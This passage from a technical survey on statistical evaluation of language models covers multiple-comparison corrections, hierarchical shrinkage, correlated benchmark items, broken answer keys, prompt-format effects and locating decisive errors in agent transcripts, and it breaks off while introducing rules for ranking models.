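Some evaluators don't report results for small groups. The statistics package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives no statistics below 15 items. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) notes that the main US school assessment withholds results for groups of fewer than 62 pupils, and that this mostly affects historically underrepresented groups. Someone checking a model's fairness in rare languages would face the same problem.

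### False alarms

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If an evaluator tests 40 independent groups and the model has no weak groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The lowest group score also tends to exaggerate the model's weakness in that group. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of 40 groups, and each group has 50 items. The lowest of the 40 scores will be around 45% on average. If a developer collected training data for that group and tested the model on new items, the score would return to about 60% even if the data had no effect, and the developer might well credit the data.

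Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found this pattern in real results. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents and looked for question properties associated with more or fewer errors. Of 34 properties, 20 showed a gap in error rates of at least 10 points in the first part of the data. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test, and none passed after correction for the number of tests. That one property's gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-back questions.

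*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) sorts several common corrections by what they limit. The Bonferroni and Holm methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. All three start from p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The table applies them at the 5% level to made-up p-values for five groups.

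| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Geometry | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Law | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Spelling | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| History | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of groups and reports only dates. Holm relaxes the limit after each group that meets it and stops at the first that doesn't, so it reports dates and geometry. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the last group in the list that is within its own limit and reports every group down to that point, which here is four groups. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually sensible for a developer deciding what to investigate, since a false lead wastes some time but does little other harm. A public claim that a model fails speakers of a particular language should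 be held to a stricter rule.

Corrections for multiple comparisons make small groups even less informative. With 40 groups and a Bonferroni correction, distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 745 items per group, roughly twice the uncorrected number. Corrections also don't fix the exaggerated size estimates for the weaknesses that pass.

Checking suspicious groups on held-back items deals with both problems, because luck on those items didn't affect which groups were chosen. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in the long-document data so that no real patterns remained, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still flagged at least one pattern in 4.6% of trials. Requiring a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-back questions reduced this to 1.4%.

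This check reduces statistical power. Repantis and colleagues simulated their own procedure, which combines a screening step with this check. With 75 to 80 questions in each half, the gap had to be about 36 or 37 points for the procedure to find a real pattern 80% of the time. It found a 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. So if an audit of that size finds no weaknesses, that is very weak evidence that the model has none.

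### Pulling small groups towards the average

A hierarchical model offers another remedy. It treats a model's true accuracies on the groups as values scattered around an overall average, and uses the other groups to correct each score. In a simple version,

estimate = average + B × (group score − average)

B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the spread of the true accuracies and SE is the group's standard error. Suppose the average is 60%, τ is 5 points and a group scores 45%. With 50 items, B is 0.34 and the estimate is 55%. With 500 items, B is 0.84 and the estimate is 47%. The same low score counts for much more when a large group produced it.

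The analyst estimates τ by checking whether the group scores vary more than chance would explain. If they don't, τ is close to zero and every estimate moves almost to the average. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how people perceive foods, is close to this case. Its categories contain 5 to 18 products, too few to say much about any one category, and the correction moved their scores about 91% of the way to the average.

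Several groups have adapted these models to AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that the UK AI Security Institute released for this purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a related method with simpler ones and found that it gave similar accuracy estimates but more efficient estimates of uncertainty. NIST cautions that the method relies on more assumptions, only some of which analysts can check.

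The formula above assumes that the groups resemble one another, which is a concern for diagnosis. If a model really does score 20% on one group of 50 items, the formula, with τ at 5 points, would give 46% and nearly hide the weakness. A very low score would raise the estimate of τ, but among 40 groups perhaps not by enough. Yavuz and Kaplan found a related problem in simulated school tests, where a standard hierarchical model gave narrow intervals that missed the true value far too often. A version that borrowed less where areas differed gave intervals that contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time. Evaluators who use such a model should print the raw score and the number of items beside each estimate, so that readers can spot an unusual group.

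### Items that share a source

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Many are not, because benchmark builders write several questions about one passage or generate many problems from one template. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all the questions wrong at once. With m items from each source, the variance of the score grows by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

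where ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of templated word problems, and found a correlation of 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems made from ten templates are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

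Adding problems from the same templates barely improves precision, since going from five to ten per template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%. In SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed similarity of results within each source. For Anthropic models on DROP, a benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. This method needs a reasonable number of sources, since two passages are too few to estimate how much passages vary. When there are few sources, Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier evaluations.

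Groups of items on a narrow topic are especially likely to come from very few sources. If two templates produced all 100 date questions, a low score may show only that the model struggles with those two templates.

### Asking the same item again

Repeating an item averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having chosen those items and not others. If Var(x) is the variance in the items' true success rates, σ² is the average variance of a single answer to an item, and the model answers each of n items K times, then

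variance of the score = (Var(x) + σ² / K) / n

The table uses the values from Miller's example, in which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6.

| Different items | Answers per item | Total answers | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 13.9 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.0 points |

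For a total of 200 answers, new items are clearly better than repeats. Even unlimited repeats of 50 items can't match 200 items asked once. Repeats help a group score mainly when the evaluator has run out of items or new ones are expensive to write.

When an evaluator compares two models on the same items, subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item cancels much of the uncertainty from the choice of items, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from randomness in the answers, which repeats reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models with about 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator compares only their averages. Comparing results item by item lowers this threshold to 8 points,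 and averaging over repeats as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The same advantage applies when an evaluator compares altered items with their originals, or a new version of a model with the old one. It doesn't apply when comparing a model's scores on date questions and reading questions, because those are different items.

### Regressions hidden by three GPT-5 upgrades

Claims about single items require repeated runs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions and asked each model each question 50 times. The questions came from SuperGPQA (500 questions of graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (100 olympiad problems) and IFBench (300 tests of following instructions exactly).

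The researchers counted an item as reliably better or worse after an upgrade only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Establishing a change that large takes many repeats, because for an item that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 50 answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

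| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
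| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. A company that switched models based on the average alone would not have seen this. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because when the researchers shuffled the answers between the two versions 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

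A single run would have missed more than half of the reliable regressions. There were 202 across the nine comparisons, but only 87 of them went from right to wrong in a single run, with one randomly chosen answer per item from each model. Another 88 items went from right to wrong in that run without being reliable regressions, so about half of the apparent regressions were unconfirmed.

IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a looser one that ignores some differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04, which suggests that nearly all the decline was in exact formatting. Formatting errors matter far more to a company whose software reads the output automatically than to someone chatting with the model.

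Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models often gave inconsistent answers, so the shares would probably be lower on easier material. In their screening, 7% of the sampled items from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro had success rates between 10% and 90% for any of the three models, compared with 70% for Omni-MATH.

Their breakdown by subject shows that repeating questions does little to support claims about a topic. On military science, accuracy fell by 27.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then rose by 16 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model gave 200 answers on the subject, but to only four questions. That is enough to show that GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on some of those questions, but not that it was worse at military science in general.

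### Shortening a benchmark without losing the diagnosis

Developers test many versions of a model, so they often want to run only a small part of a benchmark. Several methods use the results of earlier models to choose that part.

Anchor Points (2024) looks for items whose results rise and fall together across earlier models and picks representative ones, called anchors. It tests the new model only on the anchors, then predicts the result on every other item from the anchor that best predicted that item for the earlier models. tinyBenchmarks (2024) fits an item response model to the earlier results, clusters the items and tests the new model on the item nearest the centre of each cluster. It uses the answers to estimate the new model's abilities, and from those its chance of success on every untested item. More recent methods such as BayesAME (2026) also aim to estimate the score on the full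 benchmark.

A short version can get the overall score right and the diagnosis wrong. Suppose a benchmark has six groups of equal size.

| Group | Score on full benchmark | Estimate from short version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 90% | 80% |
| History | 82% | 84% |
| Algebra | 75% | 60% |
| Law | 66% | 72% |
| Geometry | 58% | 70% |
| Dates | 40% | 45% |
| Average | 68.5% | 68.5% |

The averages are identical, but a developer using the short version would work on algebra before geometry or law.

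*Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the preservation of this information diagnostic fidelity and measures it in two ways. **Profile alignment** is the rank correlation between a model's group scores on the full benchmark and the estimated ones. In the example it is 0.77. **Weakness recovery** is the share of the model's three weakest groups that are also among the three lowest in the short version. In the example it is two out of three, because the short version puts algebra in the bottom three instead of law.

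The researchers, who work at Huawei, also propose a method called DiagAnchor. It first gives every group one question, if the budget allows, and then divides the rest in proportion to

weight = Nᵝ

where N is the number of items in the group. With β = 1, groups get questions in proportion to their size, and with β = 0 they get equal numbers. The default is β = 0.5, the square root of the size. For three groups and a budget of 68 questions, the rule gives:

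| Items in group | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| 400 | 23 | 21 | 14 |
| 25 | 22 | 6 | 2 |

Within each group, DiagAnchor clusters the items by earlier models' results and tests the new model on the most typical item in each cluster, called an anchor. It gives more weight to earlier models whose results on the anchors are closest to the new model's. To predict the new model's score on an untested item, it takes the weighted average of the earlier models' scores on that item and adds a correction from a similar anchor. If the earlier models averaged 0.6 on the anchor and the new model scored 1, the correction is +0.4. An untested item on which they averaged 0.3 then gets a prediction of 0.7.

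The team tested the methods on eight multilingual benchmarks, with 40 to 42 model configurations for each. They treated about 70% of the configurations as earlier models and the rest as new ones. An automatic labeller sorted each benchmark's items into 16 to 35 capability groups. The table gives the average results when each method was limited to 10% of the items.

| Method | Correlation with full ranking of models | Profile alignment | Weakness recovery |
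| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 0.94 | Undefined | 41% |
| Random sampling within groups | 0.93 | 0.78 | 57% |
| Anchor Points | 0.93 | 0.69 | 63% |
| tinyBenchmarks (best version for ranking) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 63% |
| DiagAnchor | 0.94 | 0.90 | 72% |

Random sampling ranked the models almost as well as any method but missed more than half of their weakest groups. Its profile alignment is undefined because it left some groups with no questions. tinyBenchmarks ranked the models best but missed about a third of the weakest groups. DiagAnchor recovered 9.0 percentage points more of the weakest groups than the next-best method but lost about 0.02 in ranking correlation. With 5% of the items, it recovered 3.9 points more and had a similar loss in ranking. With 1%, it fell slightly behind Anchor Points on weakness recovery and clearly behind on ranking.

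Equal allocation (β = 0) was even better for diagnosis. Weakness recovery at the 10% budget rose to 75%, compared with 65% under allocation by size. An evaluator who wants a profile should therefore not sample groups in proportion to their size, which is what simple random sampling does on average.

Much of the recovery probably comes from weaknesses that most models share. One of the benchmarks, SAGE, has 571 items in 16 groups, so a 1% budget allows six questions, yet DiagAnchor still recovered 66% of the weakest groups. Six answers can't reveal much about 16 groups, so most of that information must have come from the earlier models. The comparison lacks a useful baseline, which would be to name the groups on which earlier models did worst without testing the new model at all. Like FailureScope, these methods are poorly suited to finding a weakness that only the new model has.

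The full benchmark is also an imperfect reference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its groups have very few items, so chance may partly determine which three rank as weakest. The labeller agreed with a human annotator on 87.5% of items similar to its training data and 80% of others. However, DiagAnchor kept its lead at the 5% and 10% budgets when the new models were all more recent than the earlier ones, as they would be when a developer used it.

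### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with a limited number of answers to spend could divide them as follows:

1. Decide how large a weakness must be to matter, and calculate how many items per group it takes to detect. If the budget can't cover that for every group, merge some groups or plan a screening round.
2. Compute every useful metric that needs only the existing answers. Run metrics that need altered items on the screening items alone.
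3. Give the groups roughly equal numbers of items, from as many separate passages, templates or projects as possible.
4. Screen all the groups with a few items each, then spend new items on those with low scores, correcting for the number of groups retested.
5. Repeat the screening items once, unaltered, to see how many answers change by chance. Save long runs of repeats for claims about particular items.

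For example, suppose a model's overall accuracy is 60%, its true accuracy on one of 40 groups of items is 40%, and the evaluation is limited to 4,000 answers. Testing the model on 100 items from each group would use all 4,000. With Bonferroni's correction, this would find the weak group about three times in four.

A screening round of 25 items per group takes 1,000 answers. If the evaluator retests every group that scores below 50%, the retest will include the weak group 85% of the time, as well as about six others that scored low by chance. Testing each of these groups with 100 new items takes about 700 more answers. This plan also finds the weak group about three times in four, and it leaves 2,300 answers for other purposes.

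| Use | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Screening 40 groups with 25 items each | 1,000 |
| 100 new items for each low-scoring group | About 700 |
| Screening items again with typos | 1,000 |
| Screening items again, unaltered | 1,000 |
| Ten repeats of 30 items that the typos seemed to break | 300 |

The new items can come from parts of the benchmark that the evaluator hasn't used yet. If no unused parts remain, someone has to write the items, which may cost more than generating the model's answers.

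*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the uncertainty in agents' scores by source and shows that adding tasks reduces only the part that comes from the choice of tasks. To learn whether a weakness comes from the model or from the software that runs it as an agent, the evaluator also has to test the model with several kinds of that software.

Both plans for the 40 groups would usually miss a smaller weakness. If the weak group's true accuracy were 50%, each plan would find it only about one time in ten. Finding it 80% of the time in a single round would take about 400 items per group, or 16,000 in all. An evaluator who can't collect that many would do better to test ten groups with enough items each than to publish scores for 40.

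## Tracing a low score to its cause

Even with enough items to be sure that model B scores about 20% on date questions, an evaluator doesn't yet know why. The cause could be anything from a lack of calendar knowledge to a grader that rejects the model's date format.

A proposed cause should predict which new items the model will fail, and those failures should disappear when the evaluator removes the cause. Suppose the proposed cause is that model B doesn't know which years are leap years. The model should then fail new questions such as how many days separate 20 February and 5 March 2024, but pass similar questions about dates within one month. It should also pass the leap-year questions once the prompt lists the leap years. Neither result is enough alone, because the leap-year questions may also be longer or involve harder sums, and a hint can help for reasons unrelated to leap years.

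The possible causes are best checked in this order:

| Possible cause | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answer key | An expert solves the item without seeing the key |
| Faulty grading | Someone reads the answers that the grader marked wrong |
| Prompt format | The model answers the same item in other formats |
| Missing tools or context | The evaluator supplies the tool or document |
| Lack of knowledge | The evaluator supplies the missing fact |
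| Faulty reasoning | The evaluator supplies a step of the working |

The first two checks need no new answers from the model, and a fault in the key or the grader makes all the later checks unreliable.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

Leading models scored poorly on several physics benchmarks in 2026, which suggested that they struggled with advanced physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check questions from their own subfields. The physicists reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

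| Source of the failure | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Flawed question or answer key | 143 |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| Model's answer was wrong | 12 |

In one question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key gave √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading software compared their written form and gave no credit.

A corrected score can rise simply because questions the model failed were removed. Auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86 in an earlier run. Its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but removing 86 failures would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives better evidence that faulty questions or answer keys had lowered the score. Experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions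 or their keys, dropped only one and kept the same grader, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Faulty items account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys, so every right answer to them counts as wrong. A model that gets 60% of the sound items right has 430 recorded failures, and 12% of them come from the wrong keys. For a model that gets 95% of the sound items right, the share is about half.

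Coding benchmarks have the same problem, because they use hidden tests to decide whether a program is correct. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected programs that worked. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

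Some of the broken tasks make models look better than they are. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones. Tests that check too little let incomplete programs through. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found it in only 4.1%. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of passes as well as failures.

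### Prompt format

HELM showed that a low score can result from the format of the prompt. One of its tests, HellaSwag, measures common sense by asking which of four endings best continues a passage. When Liang and colleagues gave Meta's OPT each ending in a separate prompt and took the one to which it assigned the highest probability, OPT scored 79.1%, among the best results. When they listed all four endings together and asked for a letter, it scored 30.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who saw only the second result might well have concluded that OPT had almost no common sense.

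The joint prompt also included five worked examples, while the separate prompts had none. The comparison therefore rules out a lack of common sense as the cause of OPT's low score, but does not identify which part of the format was responsible.

Choosing one format for every model doesn't solve the problem. OpenBookQA, a science test, gave these results:

| Format | OPT | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model |
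| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate, adjusted for how likely each answer is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The models look equal in the first format and almost 40 points apart in the last. To diagnose a lack of scientific knowledge, an evaluator should use each model's best format. But OPT's score of 30.9% is still a problem for anyone who wants a model to take multiple-choice exams.

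Format effects can come from the grader. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers, Gemma's accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point.

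Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of grading, which seems right for average scores but too strong for individual questions. When people marked answers to a sample of questions from six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompt templates. On GPQA's science questions, the figure was 52%. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the averages.

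Evaluators also need to check that a prompt's format has actually changed, because a model would look perfectly robust if the format stayed the same. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) measures how often code that was supposed to change the format left it exactly as it was.

### Supplying what the model lacks

Some failures occur because nobody could answer the question as written. One question in the physics audit called for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Some SWE-Bench Pro prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Other failures occur because the model lacks a tool. A model without web search can't look up yesterday's exchange rate, and one without a calculator may set up a long multiplication correctly and still get it wrong. The evaluator should provide whatever a person doing the task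 would have, then rerun the question.

If the model still fails, it may lack a fact or be unable to reason with the facts it has. To find out which, the evaluator can supply the fact, then the reasoning. Suppose model B has failed 60 questions that depend on leap years.

| Added to the prompt | Questions now right, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 |
| A true but irrelevant fact | 5 |
| The needed fact, such as "2024 is a leap year" | 45 |
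| The first step of the working | 9 |

The first two rows show how many answers would have changed even without the needed fact. Supplying that fact corrects about 40 more, so most of these failures involve it. The evaluator should also ask "Was 2024 a leap year?" separately. If model B answers correctly, it had the fact but didn't use it, and training it on lists of leap years would probably help little.

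When a hint doesn't help, the cause is less clear, because the model may not have used the hint. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models the separate facts they needed for multi-step questions. In 7.9% to 14.6% of outcomes, the model's reasoning did not directly reflect one of the facts. Models also made mistakes after using every fact correctly. Reading a model's written reasoning helps separate these cases, although that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how the model reached its answer.

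A test that takes fewer resources is to let the model try many times. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes a failure to execution if at least one attempt to continue from a given point succeeds, and to knowledge if none does. The result depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 8 of 8 attempts 66% of the time, but all 64 of 64 only 4% of the time. The test is also unsuitable for multiple-choice items, where a model will eventually guess the answer.

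Researchers can also use another model to diagnose wrong answers. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) has a judge model compare a wrong answer with a stronger model's right one and label the cause of the error as reasoning, knowledge, both or unclear. These labels help researchers quickly decide which failures to test first, but they don't show whether supplying a missing fact would have changed the answer.

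Some failures fit neither category. After correcting the physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still mostly failed. One asked for the sum of certain symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead. It could do the physics and the calculation but answered a different question. The evaluator could state the requested quantity more explicitly and see whether the error disappears.

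### Training on data aimed at the weakness

If a model does badly because it has had too little practice with a kind of problem, more practice should help. The comparison must include a model trained on the same amount of untargeted data, since almost any extra mathematics could raise a mathematics score. Suppose the results are:

| Extra training | Weak group | Other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
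| None | 50% | 70% |
| Untargeted data | 56% | 75% |
| Targeted data | 68% | 72% |

The targeted data raises the weak group's score by 12 points more than the untargeted data does, but helps the other groups less. This is the expected pattern if the diagnosis is right.

Zeng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with EvalTree, which finds weaknesses by arranging items in a tree of capabilities. They began with Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters for programming. For each training question, they picked a weakness at random and gave GPT-4o mini its description and five example questions. GPT-4o mini then wrote the question and answered it. They trained other models on equal amounts of data based on a general description, such as "mathematical reasoning", or on weaknesses found by the rival methods TextDiff and QualEval.

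The researchers trained five models on each type of data and tested them on items they had not used to find the weaknesses. EvalTree's data gave the largest improvement on both subjects. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times that from the general description. Training on EvalTree's data also worked slightly better than training on questions taken directly from the benchmark, with answers by GPT-4o mini.

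This is good evidence that the list of weaknesses is useful to a developer, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses are right, because Zeng and colleagues measured the gain over the whole test set and not separately for the weak groups. A list of specific topics may also have produced more varied questions than one general phrase. The comparison with TextDiff and QualEval partly addresses this, since they also supply lists, but their descriptions were often broader. A stricter control would be to train another model on equally specific topics that it already handles well.

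Even if the weak group clearly improved, the cause of the low score would remain partly uncertain, because new geometry problems with full solutions could teach a model formulas it lacked, better planning or just the answer format that the grader requires.

### Disabling parts of a network

Researchers with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can switch some off and see which scores fall. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim and colleagues used this method to find which abilities a benchmark requires. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Experts shown a sample of the questions identified the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

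For each ability, the researchers estimated how much every weight affected performance on its questions. They then set the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero and ran ten benchmarks again. If P is the original score, P′ the score after the change and c the score expected from guessing,

impact = (P − P′) / (P − c)

An impact of 1 means the model has dropped to chance, 0 means nothing has changed, and a negative value means the model improved.

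Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% on the word problems in GSM8K. Its score fell to 74.2% without the weights for quantitative reasoning (an impact of 0.04) and to 73.5% without those for recalling details from a passage (an impact of 0.05). Kim and colleagues take results like these as evidence that benchmarks draw on several abilities, whatever their labels. That is plausible, since a word problem requires careful reading. But the two reduced scores differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little to show which ability matters more.

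A lower score could also reflect general damage to the model, because the weights that matter for quantitative questions may support fluent writing or following instructions too. Zeroing weights in every type of layer dropped the GSM8K score to about 10% and made the model produce repetitive, incoherent text. Restricting the change to certain layers avoided this collapse but may not have removed all the side effects.

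Kim and colleagues also report that three models had broadly consistent profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two lists of ten random numbers would typically score about 0.8 on that measure. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

Disabling weights makes a model fail items it used to pass, which can show what its successes depend on. The most important limit for diagnosis is that this does not by itself explain the failures the model already had. If a benchmark relies heavily on deduction, poor deduction is a plausible cause of a low score, but the developer still has to test this by supplying a deductive step or training on deduction.

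### Finding the decisive error in an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it gives a wrong answer. Reliability metrics can show that it often fails when someone rewords an instruction, but finding where it went wrong requires reading the transcript of its messages, tool calls and results.

Reviewers usually look for the decisive error, which *FALAT* (2026) defines as one whose correction would recover the final outcome. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gives the wrong count at step 19. The decisive error is at step 16, so someone who looked only at step 19 would try to repair the wrong part of the system.

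Often several steps could count as the decisive error. An agent might have succeeded with a better plan at step 3, or by noticing the bad plan at step 20. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge model to prefer the earliest step when candidates are similar, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't make the later step less important. If two separate mistakes would each have ruined the answer, there may be no decisive error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for individual steps as costly and often ambiguous.

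The best test is to correct the suspected step and let the agent continue from there. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the evaluator should run perhaps ten continuations from the corrected step and ten from the uncorrected one. If nine of the corrected runs succeed and only one of the uncorrected runs does, the step was decisive. DeFA uses a substitute that takes less computation, in which a language model judges whether a correction would have made the run succeed.

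Language models are still unreliable at finding the decisive step when an agent fails. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on failed runs in which people had marked the earliest decisive error.

| Model | Right step, short runs (about 9 steps) | Right step, long runs (about 29 steps) | Right agent, long runs |
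| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

These results are far better than guessing, but even the best model was wrong about nearly half the short runs and most of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models are unreliable. Identifying the agent responsible was easier, so a developer can use an automated reader to decide which component to inspect first.

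Zheng and colleagues then investigated why smaller models do so badly at this task. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's internal activations. On short runs, the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, named the right step at most 24% of the time, while the classifier found it 37% of the time. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced the answer, and the model's accuracy rose to 38%. This is much stronger evidence than the classifier alone, because removing a supposed cause reduced the failures. However, the improvement amounts to about nine runs out of 63.

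Developers with hundreds of failed runs also need to know which kinds of error recur. The best-known classification is MAST, which covers systems of several cooperating agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it as 14 kinds of failure drawn from more than 1,600 transcripts, and notes that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues, who created MAST, reported that expert annotators had a high chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 on the type of failure, but this figure doesn't cover agreement on the step at which the failure began.

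Automated labelling can badly distort the counts of rare failures. Suppose a type of failure occurs in 5% of runs, and the labelling model detects 80% of those cases but also flags 10% of the other runs. It will report the failure in 13.5% of runs, and about 70% of those reports will be false. People should therefore check a random sample of the labels for each type before a developer acts on the totals.

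The labels describe what happened but not why. One MAST label, for example, is for repeating a step the agent has already completed. An agent might do this because it has lost part of the conversation, a tool returned an unclear message, or its instructions don't include a stopping rule. The developer can try one fix at a time, by restoring the lost text, rewriting the message or adding a stopping rule, and count how many of the failed runs then succeed.

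## Reporting results as a ranking, a profile or individual items

An evaluation that traces model B's trouble with dates to leap years produces thousands of marks, repeats and altered questions, and the evaluators must decide how much of this to publish. A ranking suits a reader who must pick one model and has no unusual needs. A buyer with a particular job in mind or a developer deciding what to repair needs a profile of scores by item group. Individual items, published with the model's answers, let outsiders check the marking and test their own explanations of a failure.

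A ranking leaves out more information than a profile or individual items. It also requires a rule for combining scores, and the choice of rule can change which model ranks first.

### Mean score, weighted score and mean win rate

Let xₛ be a model's score on scenario s, and let S be the number of scenarios. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean,

mean score = (1 / S) × Σₛ xₛ

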